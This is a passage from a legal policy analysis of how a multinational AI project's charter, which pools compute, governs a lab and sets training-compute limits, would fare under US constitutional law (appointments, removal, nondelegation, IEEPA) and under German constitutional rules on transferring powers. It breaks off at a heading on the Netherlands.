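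Computing time is probably the best contribution for the half of the example charter's compute that would be in the United States. The host has practical control of a data center whoever owns it, so the other founders would give up less than it seems by letting the United States keep title. The organization could credit each month's computing at that month's market price, which would remove most of the valuation problem. For the half abroad, cash or equipment from the host countries would be simpler than shipping American chips.

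Congress should still authorize the arrangement by statute, because a court might treat time on a federal computer as government property, like the electricity in *Ashwander*. The charter should guarantee the organization a minimum number of hours and give its work priority over the host's. If Congress cut the operating budget, the United States would earn less credit and would have to pay the difference or accept a smaller share of the votes.

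## Placing international officials in charge

An international organization that has chips and models must decide what to train and when to release it. Under the example charter, most of its board members would represent foreign governments. That could conflict with the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which limits who may appoint people to important federal posts. The legal risk is fairly low if the organization runs its own lab, and high if its board gives orders to federal employees. The American majority of 52% does not remove the risk and might increase it.

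### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. For less senior posts, known as inferior offices, Congress can let the President, a court or the head of a department make the appointment without the Senate. Under the Justice Department's two-part test, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a person needs one of these appointments only if the post is a continuing position within the federal government and carries significant authority under federal law.

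The test for who is an officer comes from several Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when the government asked, for a fee each time, was not an officer because the work was only occasional. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional officials had chosen four of the six voting members. The Court held that such a commission could gather information, but could not make rules, bring lawsuits to enforce the law or decide who was eligible for public funds. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers because they had career posts and issued decisions with findings and penalties.

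In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court also ruled that inferior officers could not make final decisions that no superior in the executive branch could reverse. The secretary of commerce had appointed patent judges who could cancel patents with no such check, and the Court let the director of the patent office review their decisions.

A governor on the AI organization's board would hold a continuing post even with a fixed term, because the duties would pass to the next governor. Calling the charter interim would do little to change that, since it could last until 2045. Deciding when to deploy the world's most capable model is also significant authority. The dispute is therefore about whether the post is federal.

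### The power to fire

The President must also be able to dismiss officers who exercise executive power. In March 2025, President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the law required. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners. The justices left open whether Congress can protect officials at the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from dismissal. In a separate case the same day, they ruled narrowly that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official answer the accusations against her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

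After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot reassure the other founders by giving the American governor a term protected from presidential removal. A new president could replace the governor on the first day in office, and the new governor might cast the American 52% of the votes differently.

The foreign governors are a harder problem because the President could not fire them at all. If they exercise American executive power, the President's inability to remove them is a second constitutional defect, in addition to how they were appointed. The President could in theory appoint them as American officers with the Senate's consent. But the President would then have to be able to remove them, and Britain would hardly accept a British governor whom the President could dismiss.

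### Federal power or international power

John Yoo argued against unappointed international officials in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), which discussed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets an international organization's staff inspect chemical plants, and more than 10,000 American sites potentially qualified for inspection. A bill then before Congress would have made it illegal to obstruct the inspectors, yet no American official could have dismissed them or reviewed their choice of sites.

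Yoo argued that the inspectors would be enforcing federal law and therefore needed federal appointments. If the Appointments Clause applied only to people already working for the government, Congress could have avoided the result in *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to a private group such as Common Cause. The same argument applies to a board that directs a US-controlled AI lab. The board would manage federal property, and Americans who disliked its decisions could not vote out the Japanese governor or elect a president who would remove that governor.

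The reply is that such officials hold office under a treaty between several countries, not under the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*, from May 1996, concluded that an officer must hold a position of employment within the federal government, and that members of international bodies do not, unless their job is to represent the United States. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in 1796 when he defended a treaty with Britain that set up joint commissions. He described the commissioners as "arbitrators between the two Countries" who were not officers in a strict sense.

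The Justice Department changed its reasoning in *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion. The opinion replaced the requirement of federal employment with a test of whether a continuing position carries part of the federal government's sovereign power, mainly the power to bind the government or other people. This weakened the 1996 argument about international officials. State officials remained exempt because their power comes from their own states, and foreign governors could make a similar argument. But according to a footnote, the analysis would differ for a state official who needed federal authorization to act. A Japanese governor would need such authorization to have any say over a lab in California.

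The 2025 opinion is more helpful to an international organization. It treats the two earlier opinions as largely consistent but states that the clause applies only to people and bodies that are part of the federal government. It cites a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court held that members of Puerto Rico's financial oversight board were not federal officers because their powers were mainly local. However, the Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion four days before President Biden left office. A later administration could withdraw it, and courts do not have to follow it.

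The reply is convincing for an organization that does its own work with its own staff. It is much less convincing for a board that runs a federal lab, because the governors would be directing the federal government's work even if their posts were international.

### Trade panels

Foreigners have had binding authority over American agencies' decisions since the 1988 trade agreement with Canada. When the United States puts extra duties on imports that it considers unfairly cheap or subsidized, companies can ask a panel, instead of an American court, to review the decision. The two countries involved choose the panelists, who apply the law of the importing country, as the D.C. Circuit explained. Canadian panelists can therefore overrule an American agency on a question of American law. NAFTA and its successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, kept the system.

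Two groups have challenged the panels under the Appointments Clause and other parts of the Constitution, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed both cases without deciding whether the panels are constitutional. In 1997 it dismissed a trade group's suit for lack of standing (Wald, in *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton*). Only a party to a panel proceeding can bring such a case (Congressional Research Service, *NAFTA Binational Panel System*). The court dismissed a later challenge by American lumber producers on December 12, 2006 (Harvard Law School, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA*, 2006). By then, no duties remained for a panel to review (Opinio Juris, *NAFTA Remains Constitutional*, 2006).

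The U.S. Lumber Coalition's *USMCA Chapter 10 Binational Panel Review Should Be Eliminated* still objects that panels including non-citizens issue binding decisions, although their members have not been appointed in the way federal judges must be.

The panels' long survival is weak support for an AI board, because courts have not approved the panels and each panelist serves for a single case. The panelists resemble the merchant in *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), whom a customs official picked to help value one importer's goods. The valuation was final, but the Supreme Court held that the merchant was not an officer because the job ended with the case. A governor who serves on an AI board for years could not rely on that reasoning.

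### Inspectors and generals

Congress compromised on the chemical inspectors. Yoo had suggested relying on plant owners' consent, and a bill the Senate passed in 1997 required the government to ask for consent and to get a warrant if the owner refused. The law Congress enacted in 1998 works in much the same way, so an American judge decides whether inspectors may enter a private plant against the owner's wishes.

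An AI statute could use the same method for inspections of private data centers. If inspectors only report what they find, their work is also close to the information gathering that *Buckley* allowed. The method does not help a board whose job is to give instructions.

American soldiers have served under foreign commanders, which looks like a better precedent. In 1918 President Wilson placed American forces in France under the French General Foch. In the 1990s the United States put some troops under UN commanders, and Congress tried to restrict the practice. The House passed one restriction in 1995, and President Clinton vetoed a defense bill partly because it contained another. Congress then removed the provision and had not passed a similar one when the Congressional Research Service published *Peacekeeping*.

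The Office of Legal Counsel's *Placing of United States Armed Forces* (1996) advised that a bill to cut off money for troops under UN operational or tactical control was unconstitutional, because the commander in chief alone chooses who commands American forces in the field. A footnote adds that foreign commanders would be performing "specific military functions" at the President's request and would not hold federal offices.

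This is the official statement most favorable to international control, but most of its reasoning depends on the President's military powers. A president has no similar constitutional power to choose the managers of a civilian AI lab. The President can also take troops back from a UN commander, whereas the example charter is meant to make American control harder to restore. The 2007 opinion also makes the precedent less secure, because it lists commanding military force for the government among the sovereign powers that officers exercise. Foreign command of American troops is easier to defend when it lasts for only one operation.

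### Four ways to run the lab

The legal exposure depends heavily on whom the board can give orders to. The table starts with the riskiest design.

| Design | Exposure | Change that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The board directs federal employees | High | An American officer can review and refuse every instruction |
| The board instructs a US contractor | High if the contract is with the government, fairly low if it is with the organization | The organization signs the contract and pays the company |
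| The organization owns and runs its own lab | Fairly low | The lab does no work on behalf of the US government |
| The board advises a US official who decides | Very low | None needed, if the official is really free to refuse |

If the government nationalized a developer, making its researchers federal employees, and a statute required them to train whatever the international board chose, foreign governors would be making final decisions inside a federal agency. Under *Arthrex*, even properly appointed inferior officers cannot do that, and under *Slaughter*, the President must be able to fire whoever exercises the agency's executive power. The board's instructions could go through an American director, but that would solve the problem only if the director had real authority to refuse them.

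A better solution would be to lend the researchers to the organization. Federal law already lets agencies do this, normally for up to five years. The researchers would then work on the organization's project instead of carrying out a federal program under foreign orders.

The board's legal position depends on who hires the contractor. If the Energy Department hired OpenAI and Congress required the company to follow the board's instructions, the board would be managing a federal program. The 2007 opinion explains that ordinary contractors are not officers because they supply goods and services and have no governmental power. That reasoning applies to the company, but not to the people instructing it. If the organization instead hires OpenAI with its own money, as planned in the example charter, the board is exercising a customer's rights under a contract.

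An organization that owns its lab is in a similar position, because an owner does not need federal power to direct its own staff. The International Monetary Fund is a reasonable comparison, since its foreign directors vote on loans financed partly with American money without holding federal appointments. The risk increases if the organization also decides whether outside American companies may train large models. That looks more like the licensing and rulemaking that *Buckley* reserved for officers, and it raises a separate question about delegating power over private parties.

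Limiting the international board to an advisory role is the safest design, because an adviser cannot bind anyone. But it is the least attractive design to the other founders, who would give up their own large training runs in return for recommendations that the United States could ignore. The charter could partly protect them by letting them resume training if the American official rejected the board's advice on a major decision.

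If an international official were not properly appointed, a court could cancel that official's orders to a federal lab. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court set aside a ruling by military judges for this reason. But a court could not retrieve model weights that the lab had already published on such an order.

### What 52% of the votes can do

Under the example charter, the United States alone could pass any ordinary decision and block any major one. It might also be able to pass a major decision alone, depending on which shares count toward the total.

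If every share counts, the nine founders together have 67 points, a third of a point more than a major decision needs. Any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision unless a country outside the nine supported it. If the eight divided their 15 points equally, each could do this. If they divided them by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 points, and the remaining founders could pass a major decision without it. New Zealand would also fall below the 1% of investment that Forethought would require for a seat on the board.

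If only voting shares count, the result depends on who buys the remaining 23%. The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Who has bought the 23% | Total votes | US share | US and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies, all of it | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Countries, 2 points so far | 79 | 65.8% | 84.8% |
| Countries, all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |

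The United States would lose its two-thirds majority as soon as countries had bought more than one point. Sales to companies would not affect that majority, because companies' shares have no votes. The draft does not list share sales among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently use its simple majority to sell only to companies. The other founders should ask for a guaranteed portion of the shares for countries, or for the rule in Forethought's summary that six of the nine founders must also agree.

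### Why a majority is not enough

If the President properly appoints the American governor, an American officer arguably makes every ordinary decision under the charter in effect, since nothing passes without the American vote. This is not true of major decisions if the United States needs other countries' votes to pass them. The President could stop the board from deploying a model but could not make it deploy one. If the board were running a federal lab, foreign governors would then share control over the most important part of the work.

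The American majority could also count against the organization. The 2025 opinion relies on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a case about the passenger railroad Amtrak, to decide whether a body is part of the federal government. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes because the government had created it to pursue public goals and had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Congress's declaration that Amtrak was not a government agency did not change this. An AI organization with a permanent American majority might look similar, and if it were federal, every governor with significant authority would need a federal appointment.

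A court would probably not treat a genuine nine-country organization as a federal agency. Nine governments would create it by agreement, while Congress created Amtrak by statute. The Court also distinguished Conrail, a freight railroad, from Amtrak, partly because federal control of Conrail's board was due to end once its debts to the government had fallen far enough. The example charter is also interim, so its drafters could strengthen the comparison to Conrail by setting a date when the American share falls below half, as it did at Intelsat. A court would be more likely to treat the organization as a federal agency if the other eight countries had little real influence.

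The American governor should be an officer in any case, because the 2007 opinion treats representing the United States to foreign nations as a sovereign power. Congress should also provide for a deputy to act when the seat is empty. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2000) concluded that the general law on filling vacancies does not cover the American directors at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. If the AI organization counted absent votes toward the total, an empty American seat would leave the other members with at most 48%, which is not enough to make any decision.

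### Foreign off switches

In Forethought's summary, the leaders of all nine founders could shut down the project's data centers. This raises less of an appointments problem than voting does, because the leaders could stop work but not direct it. The 1996 opinion on the separation of powers found no Appointments Clause objection to laws under which the federal government needs the consent of a state official, a Native American tribe or a private person to act. A foreign leader who can turn off a data center has a similar power to withhold consent.

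The comparison works best for data centers that the organization owns. In a federal data center, by contrast, a German chancellor could interrupt the work of an American agency. If the armed forces used the same chips, the President would have a strong objection as commander in chief. The simplest precaution is to keep federal and military work off any chips connected to the switches.

Drafters could also make the switch work more like consent, so that the chips might run for thirty days at a time and stop if a founder declined to renew permission. But thirty days could be far too long if the United States had seized the data centers. An immediate switch would protect the other founders better, though it would let New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2% of the votes, stop the whole project.

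## Letting an international body make binding rules

An organization that owns chips and models can decide how to use them without making law for anyone else. Letting its later decisions bind American companies outside the project would raise a constitutional question. The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress cannot pass that power on. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may let an international body make rules that American courts enforce. It would be safer for the organization to propose rules and for an American agency to adopt or reject them within limits set by Congress.

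### Managing property

Suppose the example charter's board decides to train a medical model instead of a coding model on the organization's own chips. The decision affects the organization's staff, contractor and members, but no outside company has to obey it. A hospital that later licenses the model has to follow the license terms because it agreed to them. Congress has given up property, which the Property Clause allows, but it hasn't given up any power to make law.

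Justice Thomas drew a similar line in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs. In his view, Congress cannot delegate the power to make rules that people can lose their life, liberty or property for breaking, but it can delegate most of its other powers, including the power to dispose of federal property. He cited a 1911 case in which the Court let the secretary of agriculture charge for grazing sheep on federal land.

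Justice Gorsuch objected that the Constitution gives all federal legislative powers to Congress alone and does not sort them in this way. Justice Thomas was also writing about delegation to the President, an American official, rather than to an international body. But if Congress lists the assets and describes what the organization may do with them, neither justice would have much reason to object on nondelegation grounds.

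The charter's limit of 10^27 FLOP on outside training is different because it would apply to a company using its own chips and money. The limit would be backed by fines and prison terms, and Thomas would not let Congress delegate the power to make that kind of rule, however clearly it worded the statute.

### How much Congress can leave to others

The Court's usual test is much easier to pass than Thomas's. Since a 1928 case about customs duties, the Court has asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever carries out the law. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the power it gives. It must give more guidance when the power could affect the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter.

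The latest major application is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Telephone and internet carriers must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions "sufficient" to support the programs. Every quarter the FCC works out what share of their revenue carriers must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax.

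The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC may collect neither less nor more than the programs need. Congress had also limited what the programs could pay for. For example, the FCC has to consider whether a service is essential to education, health or safety and whether most households already buy it.

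Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. They thought a law delegating the power to tax should normally set a rate, or at least a cap. Kagan replied that this rule would threaten the laws that fund several banking regulators. She added that it would produce odd results, because a law with an enormous cap would pass while one with strict conditions but no number would fail.

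A law letting the Commerce Department adjust an AI training limit could probably satisfy the majority's test. The policy might be to stop companies from training models that can automate AI research before anyone has checked them for safety. The boundaries might be a list of factors to consider and a range, such as 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. A range would also help persuade justices who want stricter rules. If the department charged companies for permission to train, Congress should set a maximum fee, which would answer the dissenters' main objection with little downside.

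This is a good deal of freedom, but the Court could still reduce it. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that all three main opinions in the case tied the acceptable amount of discretion to the size of the power. Another post there suggests that the majority left the test alone because the Court had already found other ways to restrain agencies. It had stopped deferring to their readings of unclear statutes and had developed the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for executive measures of vast significance.

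### Private advisers and foreign boards

A private nonprofit company, owned by an association of carriers, administers the carriers' fund. It estimates the programs' costs and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had let this company set the charge.

The Supreme Court drew on two older cases about coal. In 1936 it struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, whose interests often conflicted with theirs. In 1940 it upheld a law under which private producers only made proposals, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court treated the administrator like the producers in the 1940 case. The FCC appoints the administrator's directors, approves its budget, and reviews its figures before publishing the charge. According to SCOTUSblog, Kagan concluded that the FCC "is in control" in every way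 that matters constitutionally.

An international organization is neither a private company nor a federal agency, so these cases don't apply directly. But the concern behind the 1936 case fits the example charter quite well. Some founding members will have their own AI companies, and a vote to tighten the limit on American developers could help those companies. If the organization only recommends a limit and an American agency can refuse it, the arrangement looks much more like the one the Court upheld in 1940.

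Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but suggested the answer might be different for an agency that makes policy independently of the President. That concern has weakened for American agencies now that presidents can fire most commissioners, but it would be strongest for a board shared with eight other governments.

### The methyl bromide case

The closest American ruling on an international body's power to make binding rules concerns methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developed countries to stop making and using it by 2005, except for uses that the member countries agreed were "critical". Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow exceptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol.

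The United States asked for exemptions totaling about 10,000 metric tons. In March 2004 the members agreed to these amounts for 2005:

| | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Critical uses in the United States | 8,942 |
| Of which new production | 7,659 |
| Of which existing stocks | 1,283 |

As conditions of the agreement, each country was supposed to take every feasible step to reduce its use, and to take account of its existing stocks before allowing new production. EPA then allowed the full 8,942 tons of use and 7,659 tons of production. American stocks were apparently at least as large as the year's allowance, but EPA did not reduce new production to reflect them. It also let users without a critical need buy from the stocks.

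The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that Congress had told EPA to follow the Protocol, that the Protocol left the exemption to the members, and that EPA had ignored the conditions the members set.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA. Judge Randolph (2006) held that the members' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so American courts could not enforce them and EPA's rule was lawful even if it was inconsistent with them. Randolph compared the case to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he argued, no one would think that American law had changed.

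Constitutional doubts explain much of this reasoning. If the decisions were law, Randolph wrote, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent. Because courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid such problems, Randolph treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other. The other members' behavior supported this reading, since they met again to approve exemptions for 2006 and did not use the Protocol's procedure against countries that break the rules.

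The Protocol bans methyl bromide except to the extent that its members agree to permit it, so EPA could not allow any new production without their decision. This weakens the reasoning, because it is hard to see why the permission should count in American law when the conditions attached to it do not. Randolph answered that the Protocol itself contains no such conditions, so the members were filling a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words.

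Judge Edwards agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He reasoned that nothing in the Protocol suggested that the decisions would bind American courts, and that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term. He stressed that the court was not deciding whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose judgments it has promised to accept. The Supreme Court took up a question of that kind two years later in *Medellín*.

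Congress has also gone further than the case might suggest, because the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments", which let the Protocol's members tighten some controls without new ratification. The members set the 2005 deadline for methyl bromide through an adjustment in 1997. But when Congress wrote that deadline into the act, it required EPA to follow the schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", so later changes to the schedule would not alter EPA's duty under that section.

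Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether Congress can adopt future adjustments in advance. The act is good evidence that Congress believes it can, but that belief is weak support for a project that depends on an enforceable limit.

### The scholars' debate

Randolph cited articles by two law professors, Julian Ku and Edward Swaine, as evidence that the constitutional question was open. Ku argued in 2000 that giving federal power to international organizations weakens the accountability that the Constitution is meant to secure. Americans cannot vote out a foreign delegate as they can a senator or president. Swaine was more favorable in 2004. He accepted that the Constitution's structure limits such transfers, but argued that spreading power among several bodies can also protect that structure, for instance by making the federal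 government's treaty power less of a threat to the states.

In 2003, Curtis Bradley proposed a practical compromise in which courts would presume that an international body's decisions have no effect in American law until Congress or an agency acts on them. The United States could still join the body and accept duties toward other countries. The ruling on methyl bromide comes close to this presumption, but leaves open what happens when Congress clearly tries to override the presumption.

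Others think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle argued in 2008 that governments rarely give international bodies much real power and usually keep ways to limit or escape those bodies' decisions. Hathaway argued the same year that critics overlook the role of consent and that a country can gain from accepting limits that also bind others.

These arguments are convincing for most existing organizations, which mainly advise their members or manage their own programs, but less so for the example charter, because its board could change a rule for private companies by simple majority. Bradley's presumption would suit the charter better, since it would let the United States take part without asking judges to enforce a number that no American body had adopted.

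### Tariffs and major questions

The tariff case shows how risky it would be for a president to try to avoid all this by relying on a broad existing statute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to unusual foreign threats with steps such as blocking or regulating transactions in foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used the Act's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

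On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The six justices agreed that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that Congress uses words like "duty" when it lets presidents set tariffs. They disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach that result.

Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine in a section that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He thought Congress would not hand over so much of its power to tax in vague language, and noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. The government had predicted that trade agreements reached because of the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. In an earlier case, the Court had required clear authority before the government could cancel $430 billion of student loans.

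Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. IEEPA lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 possible powers. None of the other 98 is a power to raise money, so Kagan thought it unlikely that the power to "regulate" imports was one.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. They thought IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs, and that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes anyway. Congress often deliberately gives presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs. In 1936, for example, the Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not use the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept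 it at all.

Gorsuch would make a smaller exception, for cases where the President also has some constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. Both justices cited the same article by Bradley and Jack Goldsmith to support their views, so the scholarship is unlikely to settle the matter.

### Moving a lab under an emergency law

Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign AI programs and uses IEEPA to order OpenAI to move its weights to the organization's data center in Canada. This order would fit the statute's words better than the tariffs did. IEEPA lets the President "direct and compel" the transfer or export of property in which a foreigner has "any interest". If foreign funds own shares in the company, the government would argue that those funds have an interest in its models. It would also cite *Dames & Moore*, in which the Court upheld a forced transfer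 of Iranian assets.

The order would probably still fail, because those assets belonged to Iran and OpenAI's weights belong to an American company. IEEPA also gives no power to take ownership, as the Justice Department advised during the hostage crisis. In the tariff case, Justice Jackson noted that a 1941 amendment to IEEPA's wartime predecessor had included the power to take ownership of foreign property, and that Congress left it out in 1977. A president could perhaps force a company to move its weights, but could not use IEEPA to make the organization their owner.

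Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would presumably treat an order to move a company valued at $852 billion, about twice the value of the student loans, as a major question. Kagan's group would likely read IEEPA as a law for controlling foreign property, not for sending an American company's main asset abroad. Kavanaugh's group would be more open to the order, but would still need to find a real foreign interest in the weights and a threat that came largely from abroad.

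If the government already owned the lab, IEEPA would help even less, because the power to dispose of federal property belongs to Congress. A president could cite the constitutional power to negotiate with other countries, but negotiating an agreement does not require giving the lab away, so Gorsuch's exception would probably not apply. Kavanaugh's exception might, but it only removes the requirement that a statute be especially clear. A court would still have to find a statute that covers the transfer.

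The remedy is a statute that names the organization and the assets and expressly permits moving them abroad. The statute is needed even under Thomas's theory. As Gorsuch pointed out, even if Congress may delegate a power without limit, a court still has to decide whether Congress has delegated it.

### A tenfold cut in the training limit

Suppose the organization's board lowers the limit from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP because it is worried about better algorithms. The change would affect much smaller companies. A company with 10,000 H100s, which cost about $300 million, would need more than three years at full speed to reach the old limit but less than four months to reach the new one.

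Suppose also that an American developer is using 100,000 H100s to train a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run takes 58 days, and the board votes on day 30, when the developer has used about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The vote's effect on the run depends on how Congress has connected the organization's decisions to American law.

| Method | When the new limit binds the developer | Effect on the run | Main weakness |
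|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic incorporation | On day 30, as soon as the board votes | The developer must stop | A court may hold that Congress gave away its power to make law |
| Agency rulemaking | Perhaps nine months after the vote | The developer finishes | The agency may be slow or may refuse |
| New vote of Congress | When a bill becomes law, if it ever does | The developer almost certainly finishes | The United States may break the charter in the meantime |

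Under automatic incorporation, the statute would forbid anyone to exceed whatever limit the organization sets. The government could not punish the developer for training during the first thirty days, when it was legal, but could prosecute it for continuing after that. The developer would have a strong incentive to sue. A court could not avoid the constitutional question as the D.C. Circuit did, because Congress would have made its intention clear.

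The government's best reply would be that no cut can pass without the American delegate's vote, so Congress has delegated the decision to an American official. This argument would be respectable if the statute also told the delegate when to vote for a cut. But the United States had also agreed to the methyl bromide decisions, which the members made by consensus, and the court still had serious doubts about treating them as law.

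Congress would also find it hard to take the power back, because a president who supported the lower limit could veto a bill restoring the old one. Gorsuch raised the same concern about delegating power to presidents. A statute that uses automatic incorporation should at least keep the original limit of 10^27 in force if a court strikes down later changes. Otherwise a successful lawsuit might leave the country with no limit.

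Agency rulemaking is legally much safer. The Commerce Department would propose the new limit, take comments from companies and the public, and decide for itself whether the evidence justified the change. A court could then review the department's reasons. If the department simply copied the board's number, challengers would argue that the board had made the real decision.

Waiting for a domestic agency to issue a rule causes delay. EPA issued its methyl bromide rule in December 2004, nine months after the members' agreement. In that time, the developer's 100,000 chips could complete two training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Congress could shorten the process by copying the FCC, which publishes the carriers' charge and lets it take effect unless the agency changes it within 14 days. This would be riskier for an AI limit, because the FCC is putting forecasts into an existing formula, while the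 Commerce Department would be deciding what counts as a crime.

A new vote of Congress would remove almost all of the nondelegation risk, but Congress might take a year to act or do nothing. Meanwhile, American companies could train models at up to ten times the limit that the other founders were trying to enforce at home. If the charter made the cut to the limit binding on members immediately, the United States would be in breach from the day the body voted for it. The charter could avoid this by delaying each cut until members had time to change their own laws.

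Congress could also combine the last two methods. It could let the Commerce Department adopt any limit between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP that the organization proposed, and require a new vote in Congress for any lower limit. The department could then make the tenfold cut by rule, but a later cut to 10^25 FLOP, which would cover companies with about a thousand H100s, would need the vote.

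## How other constitutions let power pass to international bodies

If the example charter's board lowered its limit on AI training, an American court might refuse to enforce the new limit, while a Dutch court could have to apply it. The Dutch and German constitutions expressly allow the state to give public powers to international organizations. Britain and Japan have no such clause, but the British Parliament can get the same result with an ordinary statute. These four founders can therefore share power more easily than the United States can, though sharing public property is not always easier for them. A lawsuit in Germany could also delay the whole project for years.

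### Germany

Article 24 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the federal parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organizations by statute. These are powers to bind people inside Germany, for example through rules or court judgments. The statute approves the treaty and allows the organization's decisions to apply in Germany without another German law.

Since 1992, Article 23 of Germany's Basic Law has set stricter conditions for transferring powers to the European Union. Both the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must approve a transfer. If the transfer changes the constitution in substance, even without altering its text, two thirds of each chamber must approve it.

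In 2013, 25 EU countries signed an agreement to create a Unified Patent Court, which would take over many patent cases from national courts. Germany's Bundestag approved it unanimously on March 10, 2017, but only about 35 of its more than 600 members were present. Ingve Stjerna, a lawyer in Düsseldorf, filed a constitutional complaint. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020), five of the eight judges declared the approval void.

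The patent agreement was formally separate from EU law. The majority still applied Article 23 because only EU countries could join, the new court would apply EU law, and governments had chosen a separate treaty after failing to get enough support for an EU version. The agreement also changed the constitution in substance, since the Basic Law gives judicial power to German courts. It therefore needed the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members, not just those present.

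The majority's reason for requiring the higher vote would apply equally to AI. Parliament can reverse a constitutional amendment if it has the votes, but powers given to an international body are usually "lost" because Germany cannot easily take them back alone. If the transfer is invalid, everything the body later does with those powers in Germany is also invalid.

Three judges dissented in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020). They warned that parliament would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost any transfer with links to the EU, including some that Article 24 had allowed by ordinary statute. This prediction seems fair, since a government that can get two thirds has little reason to risk a lawsuit. The Bundestag approved the patent agreement again in November 2020, this time with the required majority.

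The example charter would probably fall under Article 24 and need only an ordinary statute, because seven of its nine founders are outside the EU and no EU institution backs it. But the EU could join later, and it already regulates the developers of the largest models, so a challenger could argue that the charter is an extension of EU policy. The government would be safest getting a two-thirds majority anyway.

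Some transfers would remain unconstitutional even with a larger majority. The court requires the Bundestag to keep functions of real political importance and overall control of the budget, and it bars parliament from giving an organization undefined powers. It developed these limits mainly in cases about the EU, but they rest on basic democratic principles, so it would probably apply them to an AI organization too.

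Forethought's draft charter obliges members to "abide by the other agreements" of the organization, without defining what those agreements may cover. The board could set the training limit at any number, and on one reading of the voting rules, the United States could amend the treaty alone. A German judge would very likely object to these provisions. The drafters could answer most of the objection by limiting the board to a fixed range and requiring a new Bundestag vote on every treaty amendment.

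Germany's financial commitment would need a similar limit. If the project raised $1 trillion from its shareholders and the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, Germany would owe $18.75 billion. The Bundestag could approve that sum, but a promise to pay for whatever training runs the board later chose would be much harder to defend.

### The Netherlands

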